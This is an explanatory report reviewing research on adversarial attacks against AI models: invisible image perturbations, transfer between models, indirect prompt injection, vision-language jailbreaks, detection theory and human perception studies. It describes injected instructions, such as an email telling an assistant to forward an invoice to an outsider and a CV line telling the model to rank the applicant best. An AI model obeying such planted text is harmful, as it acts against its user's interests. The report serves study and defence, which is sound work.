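# Adversarial attacks on AI: the evidence that they are hard to notice, carry over between models and succeed in practice

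## What an adversarial attack is, and the three claims made about it

An adversarial attack is an input designed to make a trained AI model behave against the wishes of its developer or its user. A model here is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers, called parameters, that have been tuned on examples during training. The input can be a photograph, a recording, a question typed into a chatbot, or a web page that the chatbot reads for a user. The attacker doesn't need to break into anything or change any code, because the input itself causes a model that handles ordinary inputs well to do the wrong thing. In 2004, spammers were already getting past learned filters by adding innocent words to their messages. The subject took its present form after 2013, when researchers found a similar but much stranger weakness in the neural networks used for modern image recognition. Three claims about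 such attacks have since become common: that people do not notice them, that an attack built on one model also works on others, and that they succeed reliably.

### A photograph and an email

*Hacking AI* (Lohn, 2020), a primer for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), demonstrates an attack on a photograph of Healy Hall, a landmark on the Georgetown campus. A common image recognition model, MobileNetV2, first labelled the building a castle with 85.8 percent confidence, a reasonable guess since the model had no label for universities. Lohn's program then made a series of small changes to the picture. It still looked the same to a human, but the model was now 99.9 percent confident that it showed a triceratops.

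An adversarial example is an ordinary input changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. A digital photograph, for instance, is a grid of pixels, each with red, green and blue brightness values from 0 to 255. The attacker changes the original image x to x + η, where every entry of η must lie between −ε and +ε. The limit ε, called the perturbation budget, might be 8 steps out of 255. A program that can read the model's parameters works out whether a small increase or decrease in each value would raise the score of the wrong label. It makes those changes, cuts back any that exceed the budget, and repeats. Many tiny changes that push the output the same way can add up to a large change in it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, needed only one such step, with a budget equal to the smallest difference an 8-bit image can record, to make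 a network label a panda as a gibbon.

Now suppose a person asks an assistant built on a large language model to summarise the morning's email. One message is from a stranger, who has included an instruction for the assistant to find a recent invoice and send it to an outside address. If the assistant does so, it has understood the message but wrongly treated part of the material it was summarising as an order.

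In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material that a model reads to make the model act against its user's interests. Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, demonstrated this against the GPT-4 version of Bing's chat. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) attributes the weakness to developers combining their own instructions and other people's text in a single stretch of natural language, with no reliable boundary between the two. The planted instructions can be visible, or they can consist of characters that software processes but does not display, a method that *Generative AI Models* (2024) describes for websites, emails and documents. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) gives the example of an employer who asks a model to assess a CV containing a line that tells the model to rate the applicant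 the best candidate.

The harm an attack can cause depends on what the model can do. An assistant that only writes summaries can at worst mislead its reader. An agent, which is a model that can use tools, for example to send email or run code, can carry out the attacker's instructions itself.

The altered photograph is an attack on what a model perceives, and the email is an attack on which instructions it follows. Jailbreaks are also attacks of the second kind, but the attacker is the user, who gets a model to do something it was trained to refuse. An attack can be of both kinds when the target is a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. Communications of the ACM's *When Images Fool AI Models* describes an experiment in which Ashwinee Panda and colleagues used a method from attacks on perception to jailbreak three such models, MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and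 LLaVA. They tuned the pixels of a picture until it weakened the models' safety training.

In another kind of attack, called poisoning, an attacker tampers with the data a model learns from so that the finished model has a hidden flaw. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes poisoning from attacks on a model already in use. This report does not cover poisoning because it is a different problem with its own evidence.

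### Where the claims come from

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, made all three claims in some form. For every image they tried, on every network they studied, they found a slightly changed version that the network got wrong. In a sample of 64 photographs, the average change was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps. The changes fooled the networks because of their direction. On handwritten digits, a network was never right after adversarial changes, but it was still right 51 percent of the time after random noise so much stronger that the digits were hardly readable.

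They then tested examples made for one network on others, and the results varied much more than later summaries suggest. Across six small digit classifiers, the share of examples that also fooled a second classifier ranged from 2 to 87 percent. The 87 percent figure came from a pair of simple linear classifiers that differed only in one training setting. For two networks trained on separate halves of the data, the share dropped to between 5 and 8 percent, compared with 2 to 3 percent for random noise of about the same size. Larger changes to the inputs raised the share to between 22 and 50 percent. The effect was well above chance, but it depended heavily on which two networks were involved and how much the attacker changed the inputs.

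The evidence for invisibility and for transfer also came from different experiments. The transfer tests used small images of digits, and the changes were on average more than eight times as large as those in the photographs. Szegedy and colleagues relied on their own judgement that the changes were hard to see and did not test other viewers. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues summarised the findings, writing that on some datasets the differences were "indistinguishable to the human eye" and that a variety of classifiers often get the examples wrong.

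Policy papers repeated the claims to governments. Comiter (2019), in *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, described alterations to digital images as "literally invisible to the human eye" and told policymakers that attacks built on a "copy model" transfer easily to the original. The report also said that these weaknesses are not bugs and cannot be patched like ordinary software, a point that did not come from the 2013 experiments. Lohn's primer said, slightly more cautiously, that such flaws "often cannot be patched".

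Some of the early dissent came from the same people. Lohn and Hoffman (2022), in *Securing AI*, also for CSET, agreed about patching but wrote that attacks on machine learning "tend to be brittle and have high failure rates", and that they had so far done less real-world damage than laboratory results implied. This is hard to reconcile with an unqualified claim that the attacks succeed reliably or carry over easily.

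### The contrast with software bugs

An ordinary software vulnerability is usually a mistake in the code, such as a missing check. Once someone finds it, a programmer can change a few lines and issue a patch that protects everyone who installs it. A model has no faulty line to correct, because its behaviour comes from data. Lohn and Hoffman give an example of the drawbacks a partial fix can have. The winning entry in one competition to harden image classifiers dropped from 79 to 62 percent accuracy and needed extra training on more than a billion images. The same kind of alteration still fooled it more than half the time.

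David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares attacks on language models with attacks on databases. SQL is a language for querying databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a command into a field meant for data, such as a name, and the database runs it. The fix is a parameterised query, which keeps the command and the data separate so that the database can never take one for the other. SQL injection is nearly thirty years old and was once very common, but this fix has made it rare on websites. A language model has nowhere to put an equivalent barrier, because it receives one run of text and predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, whether the text came from the developer or a stranger. David C therefore thinks there may never be a complete fix for prompt injection.

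The claim that the weakness "cannot be patched" is stronger than this argument supports. Developers can train a model against a known attack. Goodfellow and colleagues cut a digit classifier's error on one type of adversarial example from 89.4 to 17.9 percent that way. Developers can also mark outside text as data rather than instructions, or prevent an assistant from sending email while it reads messages from strangers. And they can build the surrounding system so that one wrong answer does little harm. In Lohn's example, a car's camera misreads a stop sign, but the car brakes anyway because its radar has detected crossing traffic. These measures don't remove the weakness, but they can change how often attacks work and what they achieve, which are the points in dispute.

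### A weak and a strong form of each claim

People who disagree about the three claims are often defending different versions of them. Each claim has a weak and a strong version below, and the strong version is what someone might believe after reading the policy papers.

| Claim | Weak form | Strong form |
|---|---|---|
| People do not notice attacks | A person who is not looking for an attack will often miss it in ordinary use | Nobody, and no program, can tell an attacked input or its effects from normal ones, even when checking for attacks |
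| Attacks transfer | An attack built on one model sometimes works on another, more often than a random change of the same size | An attack built on a model the attacker can inspect will usually work, unchanged, on any other model, commercial ones included |
| Attacks succeed | An attacker with enough time and attempts will find some input that works | A typical single attempt reaches the attacker's full goal against a defended system |

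Whether an attack is invisible depends on who is looking and what they are looking at. Comiter points out that drivers can plainly see tape on a stop sign but will take it for vandalism and suspect nothing. In the email example, the planted sentence could be in large black type, because the user asked for a summary to avoid opening the messages. The attack depends instead on concealment, meaning that the user sees no sign of it in the answer. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, so the only party who could notice is a monitor, which is a person, program or model that watches a deployed model's inputs, actions or outputs for signs of attack. A monitor may easily find things the eye misses, such as characters that software does not display. Vassilev and colleagues define an adversarial example by its similarity to the original, which a distance formula can measure, and add only that such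 examples often escape human notice. A small ε means that the measured distance is small, but only tests with people looking at the pictures can show whether the change is visible.

Transfer matters because attackers usually have limited knowledge of the model they target. With white-box access, they know the model's internal parameters and can compute an attack directly, as Lohn did. With black-box access, they see only the model's answers, but they can build the attack on a surrogate model that they can inspect and hope it carries over. How much a transfer result shows depends on which models were tested and what counts as carrying over. Success between two digit classifiers that differ in one setting is weak evidence about a commercial assistant with an unknown design and filters around it. And if one model classifies an altered picture of Healy Hall as a triceratops, a second model might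 label it "palace", which is an error but doesn't help an attacker who needed it labeled as a dinosaur.

The third claim usually comes with an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. This rate means little unless the reader knows what was counted as an attempt and as a success. Suppose each try at an attack has a 1 percent chance of working, independent of the others. An attacker who can make a hundred tries before anyone steps in has a 63 percent chance of at least one success, since 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63. The success rate is therefore 1 percent if each try counts as an attempt, but 63 percent if the hundred tries together count as one.

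An attack that has to work continuously is much harder than one that has to work once. Lohn and Hoffman imagine a pattern painted on a mobile missile launcher to hide it from an image recognition system, where a single frame from a badly shaded angle could give the launcher away. If the paint had a 99 percent chance of working in each frame, again independently of the others, it would hide the launcher through ten seconds of video at 30 frames a second only about 5 percent of the time. Real frames resemble their neighbours, so the true figure would probably be higher.

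The defence an attack faces matters as much as how often the attack succeeds. A defence can look strong against earlier attacks but fail against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and changes the attack to suit it. A success rate tests the strong form of the claim only if it is reported with the defence used and whether the attacker knew about it.

No single kind of study can settle all three claims. A proof can show that a harmful small change must exist without showing that anyone could find it or that a viewer would miss it. Experiments with people measure whether they notice changes under the conditions the experimenters set. Laboratory researchers can compare many pairs of models because they have access to all of them, whereas outsiders who test a commercial product face its real filters and often cannot tell why an attack failed. Organised campaigns measure how much persistence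 helps attackers. Records of real attacks show what attackers do in practice, but they omit attacks that nobody detected.

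## What mathematics says about small changes, transfer and detection

Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples using a linear classifier, a model much simpler than a neural network. It multiplies each input value by a fixed number, called a weight, and adds the results to get a score. The sign of the score determines which of two labels the classifier assigns. If x stands for the inputs and w for the weights, the score is w·x. Adding a change η to the picture shifts the score by w·η, and the attacker wants the largest shift the budget allows.

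The attacker can choose each entry of η separately within the budget ε. The best choice is +ε where the weight is positive and −ε where it is negative, because every term then pushes the score the same way. With n inputs and weights of average absolute value m, the score moves by εmn. If coin tosses decide the signs instead, each term is as likely to lower the score as to raise it, and most of the terms cancel. The sum of n such terms, each of size εm, has a standard deviation of εm√n, so the score typically moves by about that much.

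A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 input values. Brightness runs from 0 to 1, and both the aligned change and the coin-toss change alter every value by the full budget of 8/255, or about 0.0314. If the average weight is 0.001, the aligned change moves the score by 0.0314 × 0.001 × 150,528, or about 4.7. The coin-toss change moves it by about 0.012, because its effect grows only with the square root of the number of values, which is about 388. Under the standard formula for turning scores into probabilities, a picture that starts at 50 percent ends up at 99.1 percent after the aligned change and at roughly 50.3 percent after the coin-toss change.

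The two movements differ by a factor of about √n, whatever the budget. This is why the networks in the 2013 experiments could withstand heavy random noise but not tiny adversarial changes. It also explains why training on noise is a poor defence. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on images with random noise up to the attacker's budget, and it still misclassified 86 to 90 percent of adversarial examples, about as many as a classifier with no such training.

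### What the linear argument leaves out

The argument assumes a fixed size for the weights, although that size matters as much as the number of inputs. Suppose a sharper camera replaces every pixel with four nearly identical ones. The classifier then has four times as many inputs, but it needs weights only a quarter as large to give the same picture the same score, so εmn does not change. High resolution alone therefore doesn't make a classifier fragile. A classifier is fragile when its score adds up many weak signals that ordinary pictures rarely push in the same direction at once.

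Some early demonstrations also used changes that were not small. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, raising its error rate from 1.6 percent to 99 percent. The budget was 0.25, a quarter of the brightness range and about eight times the budget in the worked example. People can still read such digits easily, but that doesn't mean they would fail to notice the change.

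Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that common designs come close, because engineers choose nearly linear parts that are easy to train. Their one-step attack treats a network as linear around the picture, and its success seemed to support them. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined at bends, so researchers can compute which pieces a picture crosses as it changes. The original and altered pictures lay on different pieces, and the networks bent significantly more in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The assumption was wrong for these networks, though the attack still works on them. Many small pushes can also add up along a bent path, as long as the later ones do not cancel the earlier ones.

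The argument also does not prove that every network must be vulnerable. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that a network with enough units in a hidden layer can, in principle, represent a function that resists small changes, whereas a linear classifier cannot. However, training may not find such a function. The argument also has no direct counterpart for text, because an attacker cannot change a word by a small numerical amount such as 8/255, so it cannot explain why an assistant obeys an instruction in an email.

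### Why separate models might share a weakness

If a model behaves linearly, an attack only has to point roughly along its weights. Adversarial examples then fill broad regions instead of isolated points, and a second model with similar weights will often misclassify the same example. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained on one task all resemble the linear classifier that the same data would produce. They tested this with adversarial examples built on a deep digit network. When a linear classifier also got an example wrong, it picked the same wrong digit as the deep network 84.6 percent of the time. For a network that responds only to inputs near stored patterns, the equivalent figure was 54.3 percent. They acknowledged that their hypothesis did not explain all the mistakes that models share.

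Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked to the data to explain why separately trained models should end up with similar weights. Training rewards a classifier for using anything that predicts the label, whether or not a person would notice it. Suppose the cat pictures in some collection are on average five brightness steps lighter than a middle value and the dog pictures five steps darker, with random variation of little more than one step. Few people would see the pattern, but a classifier that used only brightness would almost always be right. An attacker allowed to change the brightness by up to eight steps could darken a typical cat picture to three steps below the middle value, on the dog side.

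Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The label y is +1 or −1. A feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, and robust if that average stays positive even after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to every input. In the invented example, the average is 0.97 before the attack and −0.58 after it, so brightness is a useful but non-robust feature. Two models that learn from similar data are likely to pick up the same non-robust features, and a change that reverses one of these features will mislead both models.

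Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each training picture slightly until an ordinary network put it in a wrong class, then labelled it with that class. A picture of a dog might be labelled "cat", for example, so to a person the whole training set looked mislabelled. They then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with their true labels. The new network scored 63.3 percent when the wrong labels were random, and 43.7 percent when all the pictures from one class got the same wrong label. Guessing would score 10 percent, and normal training scored 95.3 percent.

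The lower score, from the fixed labels, is the stronger evidence. With random labels, a little visible information about the target class can leak into the altered pictures, as Gabriel Goh showed in a reply. With fixed labels, the visible content always pointed to the wrong answer, so a network that relied on it should have done worse than guessing. The new network must have learned from the tiny changes, and what it learned also worked on normal photographs.

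Ilyas and colleagues also tested transfer by training five network designs on the mislabelled pictures. The designs that learned the most from these pictures were also fooled most often by adversarial examples built on the original network. The theory predicts this pattern, though five designs are a small sample.

Later work has limited this account more than overturned it. Ilyas and colleagues had already accepted that there could be other causes, and they cited adversarial examples by Preetum Nakkiran that did not transfer and from which a new network could not learn anything. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", blind spots in one particular set of weights that there is no obvious reason for a second model to share. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the fragile features are. It argues that if they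 were as useful as ordinary ones, a model should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) describes a further mechanism, inside the network. A network often has to represent more features than it has dimensions. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, calculates scores for 1,000 classes from 512 internal numbers. The directions that represent the classes cannot all be at right angles to one another, so changing the internal numbers along one class's direction also changes the scores for other classes. Natural images activate few features at once, which keeps this interference small, but an attacker can choose combinations of features that rarely occur in natural images.

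Stevinson and colleagues calculated the best possible attack on small artificial networks. To make a network mistake class j for class k, the attacker should change each input in proportion to how much more its internal direction overlaps with k's than with j's. This is the linear argument with an added explanation of why the weights have the values they do. The attacks found by a standard search pointed in almost the same direction as the calculated ones, with an average cosine of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means an identical direction and random changes scored 0. As the arrangement of features in two networks became more alike, the rate of transfer between them rose from 5 to 98 percent.

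Image classifiers trained on ordinary photographs also showed the predicted patterns, but the transfer figures come from the artificial networks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reached a similar conclusion from toy networks and a ResNet18. Its experiments could not control how crowded the features were in the ResNet18, so they could test cause and effect there in only one direction. Stevinson and colleagues describe interference as sufficient but not necessary to create the weakness.

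In all of these accounts, transfer depends on what two models have in common. They give good reasons to expect the weak form of the transfer claim to hold among image classifiers trained on similar data. None of them predicts how often an attack will carry over to a commercial model whose data and design the attacker does not know.

### Attacks on the input and attacks on the representation

In 2024, two research groups found that pictures which jailbroke one vision-language model had little or no effect on others. This was puzzling, since text jailbreaks and attacks on image classifiers often transfer. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that transfer depends on whether an attack changes the input itself or the representation, which is the list of numbers that a network calculates from the input on the way to its answer.

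Their proof compares two networks that compute the same function in different internal coordinates. Network A turns an input x into a representation φ(x) of H numbers and computes the score w·φ(x). Network B rotates both the representation and the weights, using Q⁻¹φ(x) and Qᵀw, where Q is a rotation. B's score is therefore the same as A's: (Qᵀw)·(Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w·QQ⁻¹φ(x) = w·φ(x).

Since A and B give the same scores for every possible input, including altered ones, any attack on the input that works on A does exactly as much harm to B. This half of the result follows directly from the assumption that the networks compute the same function. Real models don't compute the same function, so it doesn't show how well attacks transfer between them.

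Now suppose the attacker adds a change δ directly to the representation. A's score changes by w·δ, but B's changes by (Qᵀw)·δ, which equals w·Qδ. For a change of limited length, the best attack on A points along w. Its effect on B is its effect on A multiplied by the cosine of the angle between w and Qw, so the attack carries over in full only if the rotation leaves w unchanged.

If Q is a uniformly random rotation, Qw points in a random direction, and the cosine behaves like one coordinate of a random vector of length 1 in H dimensions. The squares of the vector's H coordinates sum to 1, so each square averages 1/H, and each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1/√H. For large H, the coordinate nearly follows a bell curve centered on zero, whose average absolute value is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. The expected size of the transferred effect is therefore about √(2/(πH)).

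For H = 4,096, the value in some common language models, the figure is 1.2 percent. That small effect is as likely to push B's score the wrong way as the right way. Gupta and colleagues also prove that the chance of at least a fraction t carrying over, in either direction, is at most 2·exp(−(H−1)t²/2). With H = 4,096, the chance that at least a tenth of the effect carries over is therefore less than three in a billion.

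### Whether real models differ by a random rotation

The 1.2 percent figure depends on the rotation being random, but the representations of models trained on similar data might be more closely aligned. Gupta and colleagues compared 13 versions of one Llama model that had received different amounts and kinds of further training. When two versions processed the same text, the average cosine between their representations was above 0.9. These representations were clearly not random rotations of one another, and attacks on them did carry over. The average cosine between independently developed models was below 0.05, about what a random rotation would give.

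But models can have a low cosine for other reasons. A second measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares which inputs two networks treat as similar. It runs from 0 to 1, and exact rotated copies would score 1 because rotating a representation does not affect the score. Gupta and colleagues' independent language models scored from about 0.4 to 0.99. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (Cox and Bunzel, 2025) cites typical scores between 0.32 and 0.57 for image networks. Some pairs of language models therefore come close to the assumption in the proof, while most image networks differ by much more than a rotation. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may differ by more than a rotation.

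Models may also be growing more alike. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues put forward in 2024, holds that the representations of different models converge as the models improve. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a single attack on representations might then fit many models. The evidence for such convergence is mixed:

- *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that Huh and colleagues themselves found only a very weak trend when they used CKA.
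- *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that more capable language models, including newer ones, still align better with vision models if the image captions are clean and informative. But it cautions that a network's depth and width can distort the scores.
- *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that architecture predicted CKA similarity in the middle layers better than company or training data did. A different measure was inconclusive.

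Even strong convergence by these measures would not be enough for an attack on representations to transfer. CKA ignores rotation, so two models could score 1 and still have different internal coordinates. Convergence would help an attack on the input more, because in Stevinson and colleagues' formula the best change to the input depends on the overlaps between features, and rotating the whole representation does not change those overlaps.

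The proof alone does not explain the failed picture attacks either. A picture is an input, so if two vision-language models were exact rotated copies, a picture that attacked one would attack the other just as well. Gupta and colleagues treat pictures as if they were changes to the representation because, in the models they studied, a separate component converts each picture into numbers that a language model can use. They think each model's component does this in its own way. That explanation rests on measurements of particular models and may not hold for models that learn from text and pictures together from the start.

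### Why detection is about as hard as resistance

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting altered pictures is closely linked to classifying them correctly. This matters to a developer who can't make a model classify such pictures correctly and might settle for rejecting them. Tramèr's detector is a classifier that may also answer "reject". It is robust on a picture, up to a distance ε, if it labels the original correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every version within that distance.

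Suppose a detector is robust to changes of up to 8 brightness steps, and an attacker has changed a picture by up to 4. Tramèr uses the detector to build a classifier that always gives a label. The classifier first runs the detector on the altered picture and uses the detector's label if there is one. If the detector rejects the picture, the classifier searches all pictures within 4 steps of it for one that the detector accepts, and uses that picture's label.

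The search must succeed, because the original picture is within 4 steps and the detector accepts it. Any version the search finds is at most 4 + 4 = 8 steps from the original. Within that range the detector either rejects a picture or labels it correctly, so the accepted version has the correct label. A detector that is robust at distance ε therefore yields a classifier that is robust at ε/2. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect some number of errors can correct half as many.

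The proof also works in reverse. Given a classifier that is robust up to 4 steps, a detector can reject any picture that has a differently labelled neighbour within 4 steps. Suppose an attacker moves a picture by up to 8 steps to get a wrong label. The point halfway between the original and altered pictures is within 4 steps of both. The classifier labels that point correctly, so the altered picture has a differently labelled neighbour and the detector rejects it.

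The constructed classifier cannot be run on a large image because it would have to search far too many possible pictures. It is mainly useful for checking claims about detectors. Tramèr argues that robustness seems to be limited by training data rather than computing power, and his construction needs no extra data. Researchers who report an extremely robust detector are therefore also implying a breakthrough in classification, even if the classifier would be very slow.

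He applied this test to 14 published detectors, and the results for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any then known. One detector's reported results implied 75 percent accuracy under attack at a distance where the best existing classifier reached 30 percent. Most of the 14 had been tested only against fixed attacks, and several later failed against attackers who adapted to them.

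Defences with a mathematical guarantee came close to the predicted match. One classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39 percent for changes of up to 4/255, and a separately developed detector had 37 percent for changes of up to 8/255.

The theorem does not make detection impossible. In Tramèr's comparison on CIFAR-10, the best classifier that used no outside data correctly classified about 79 percent of pictures attacked at 4/255, so a detector that did equally well at 8/255 would not be surprising. A fast detector might also exist where no fast classifier does, since the reduction produces only a slow classifier. The theorem concerns the worst change an attacker could make. A detector that falls far short of that standard can still stop crude or familiar attacks, which may be most of the attacks a deployed model receives.

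The theorem does not cover some attacks. Its proof needs a measure of distance under which two changes of size 4 never move an input by more than 8. The usual measure for a visible patch on a picture, the number of neighbouring pixels it covers, lacks this property. The theorem also doesn't cover an instruction hidden in an email, because that email isn't a slightly altered version of some correct one. And it applies only to detectors that judge one input at a time, so it leaves out a monitor that checks a user's last hundred requests and can use evidence that no single input contains.

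### Filters and computing power

Tramèr's equivalence does not fully carry over to models that generate text or other open-ended answers. A classifier chooses from a short list of labels, but a request to a chatbot can have many acceptable answers. Greg Gluch and Shafi Goldwasser have proved that for some generative tasks, detecting an attack is strictly harder than using extra computation to correct the answer, as a revised version of *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) notes.

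Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some specially constructed language models, no prompt filter can reliably tell harmful prompts from harmless ones if it runs much faster than the model and has no access to its internals. The proof assumes that certain cryptographic puzzles exist. It means that no such filter can be guaranteed to work on every model, but it doesn't show that filters on today's commercial models must fail, or how often they do.

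*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) also shows that the balance of computing power matters. It defines a transferable attack strictly, as a batch of inputs that every defender below a certain level of computing power gets mostly wrong and cannot tell from natural inputs. The paper proves that every learnable classification task has either such an attack or a defence that holds against every attacker below a certain level of computing power. In both cases the winner needs roughly the square of the loser's resources, for example a trillion operations against a million.

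This is much weaker than the strong form of the transfer claim. The theorem doesn't establish whether a particular task, such as recognising street signs, has the attack or the defence, or what happens when the two sides are evenly matched. A large AI company usually has far more computing power than the people attacking its models.

For generative tasks, Gluch and colleagues constructed a case in which neither the attack nor the defence exists when the gap in resources is slightly smaller. In the same case, a defender who does extra computation after seeing the input can withstand attacks that defeat every fixed model produced with the same training budget. The task is artificial and the proof relies on several cryptographic assumptions, but the result agrees with experiments in which reasoning models became harder to attack when they were allowed more computation before answering.

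## Experiments on what people notice and what they are never shown

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, call it a common misunderstanding that adversarial examples are imperceptible by definition. An attack can escape a person in four quite different ways:

- The change is too small to see, as in Lohn's altered photograph of Healy Hall.
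- The change is visible but looks meaningless, like tape on a stop sign or a patch of coloured speckle in the corner of a photograph.
- The attack is in the file, but software does not display it. White text on a white page has the same effect.
- The attack is on display where nobody looks, for example in an email that the user has asked an assistant to summarise.

Sharper eyesight would help only with the small changes. Hidden text escapes everyone who relies on the screen.

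### Whether people can see altered pixels

Experimenters usually test whether changes are visible by mixing altered and untouched pictures and asking people to tell them apart. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) did this with photographs of faces. When each pixel value changed by at most 4 steps out of 255, volunteers did no better than chance. When larger changes were allowed, many of them could see the difference.

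*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports a test in which participants labelled 50 pictures as altered or clean. Half had been altered to attack vision-language models. Participants flagged 42 percent of the altered pictures when the budget for changes was 16 steps and 27.4 percent when it was 8. These rates are hard to interpret without the rate of false alarms, because someone who flagged 42 percent of all pictures at random would also catch 42 percent of the altered ones. Participants also wrongly flagged more clean pictures when the changes were smaller.

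In a second test, ten people each saw 40 pictures, all altered by one of four attack methods with a budget of 16 steps. The experimenters told them that exactly half were altered and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84 percent of the pictures from one method, 54 percent from another and about 30 percent from each of the two newest. Changes with the same budget can therefore differ greatly in visibility. Because everyone had to pick half, the test does not show how many changes people would have spotted unprompted.

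*IAP* (2025) tested patches, which are changes confined to one area of a picture. The 28 participants all had a background in machine learning, and each compared 20 pairs of an altered and a clean picture. They identified the altered picture in 4.2 percent of the pairs made with a new method and 94.5 percent of those made with an older one. They could also answer that both pictures looked clean, which probably lowered the 4.2 percent figure, because a person with only a faint suspicion may well choose that answer. People who have to pick one of the two pictures might do better than chance without being aware of seeing anything.

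All of these tests come from papers that propose a new way of altering pictures, so the people who designed the tests had a reason to hope that the changes would go unseen. Careless participants also make changes look less visible than they are. *SCOOTER* (2025) proposes a stricter procedure, with a rating scale instead of a yes-or-no answer and check questions to identify inattentive participants. Despite these weaknesses, the results give good support to the weak form of the first claim for pictures, which is that some changes escape people who are actively looking for them.

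### Small changes that influence people

A change that nobody consciously notices might still affect what people think they see. Elsayed and colleagues tested this on 38 people. They designed their changes using ten image networks at once, and gave some of the networks an extra layer that blurred the picture roughly as the eye does away from the centre of gaze. Each picture appeared for about a fifteenth of a second, followed by a burst of black-and-white patterns to interrupt visual processing. The participant then had to choose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog".

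In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people some pictures with a change meant to turn one label into the other, and others with the same kind of change upside down. Flipping the change kept its strength but left it with almost no effect on the networks. People's error rate was between 4 and 9 percentage points higher when the change was the right way up.

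In another part of the experiment, neither label offered was correct. Participants might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the attacker's label more often than chance, so the changes did more than make the image harder to recognise.

But the conditions were very different from everyday viewing. Each pixel could change by up to 32 brightness steps, an eighth of the full range, or by up to 40 when neither label was right. Elsayed and colleagues deliberately made the changes large enough to notice, and found that people with unlimited time were generally not fooled. In a later version without a time limit, people confused cats and dogs 13.5 percent of the time with the attack and 8.9 percent with the upside-down control. Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge that the changes may have caused some of the original effect by covering up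 useful parts of the picture.

Their own experiments avoided both the short viewing time and the large changes. In each of three experiments, nearly 400 people compared two versions of the same picture for as long as they liked, with budgets from 2 to 16 steps. In the most informative experiment, one version of a picture of an omelette, for example, was altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants sometimes had to choose the more cat-like version and sometimes the more truck-like one. Their answers changed with the question, so they could not just have been choosing whichever picture looked more distorted.

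Across all the budgets, people chose the version that the networks predicted more often than chance, by about 5 to 7 percentage points. At 2 steps they chose it 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A neural network that had played no part in building the changes chose it 85.3 percent of the time. People would reach 52 percent if the change decided their answer in 4 trials out of 100 and they guessed in the other 96. The same calculation for the network gives about 71 trials out of 100.

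These results weaken the claim that people are unaffected by adversarial changes. Human vision seems to pick up some of the same faint statistical patterns as image classifiers, which fits the account by Ilyas and colleagues of features that really predict the label. But nobody in the omelette experiment thought they were looking at a cat. Participants could not answer "omelette", so their choices showed a slight preference that would normally have no effect on what they called the picture. When participants labelled single pictures normally, they made few errors even at 16 steps.

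This effect would therefore be of very little use to an attacker who wants a human moderator to mistake one object for another. It might matter more if it slightly changed a general impression among millions of viewers. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that someone could alter a photograph to make a politician look less trustworthy, but they did not test this.

### Visible patterns that look meaningless

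Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, studied pictures that look visibly odd, including abstract shapes, coloured static, altered handwritten digits, photographs with a small speckled patch and objects with strange surface textures. Across eight online experiments, they told 1,800 people that a machine had given each picture a surprising label, and in most of the experiments they asked people to guess the label. Choosing between the machine's label and a random alternative, participants agreed with the machine 74 percent of the time on the abstract shapes. With 48 labels to choose from, 88 percent of participants did better than chance.

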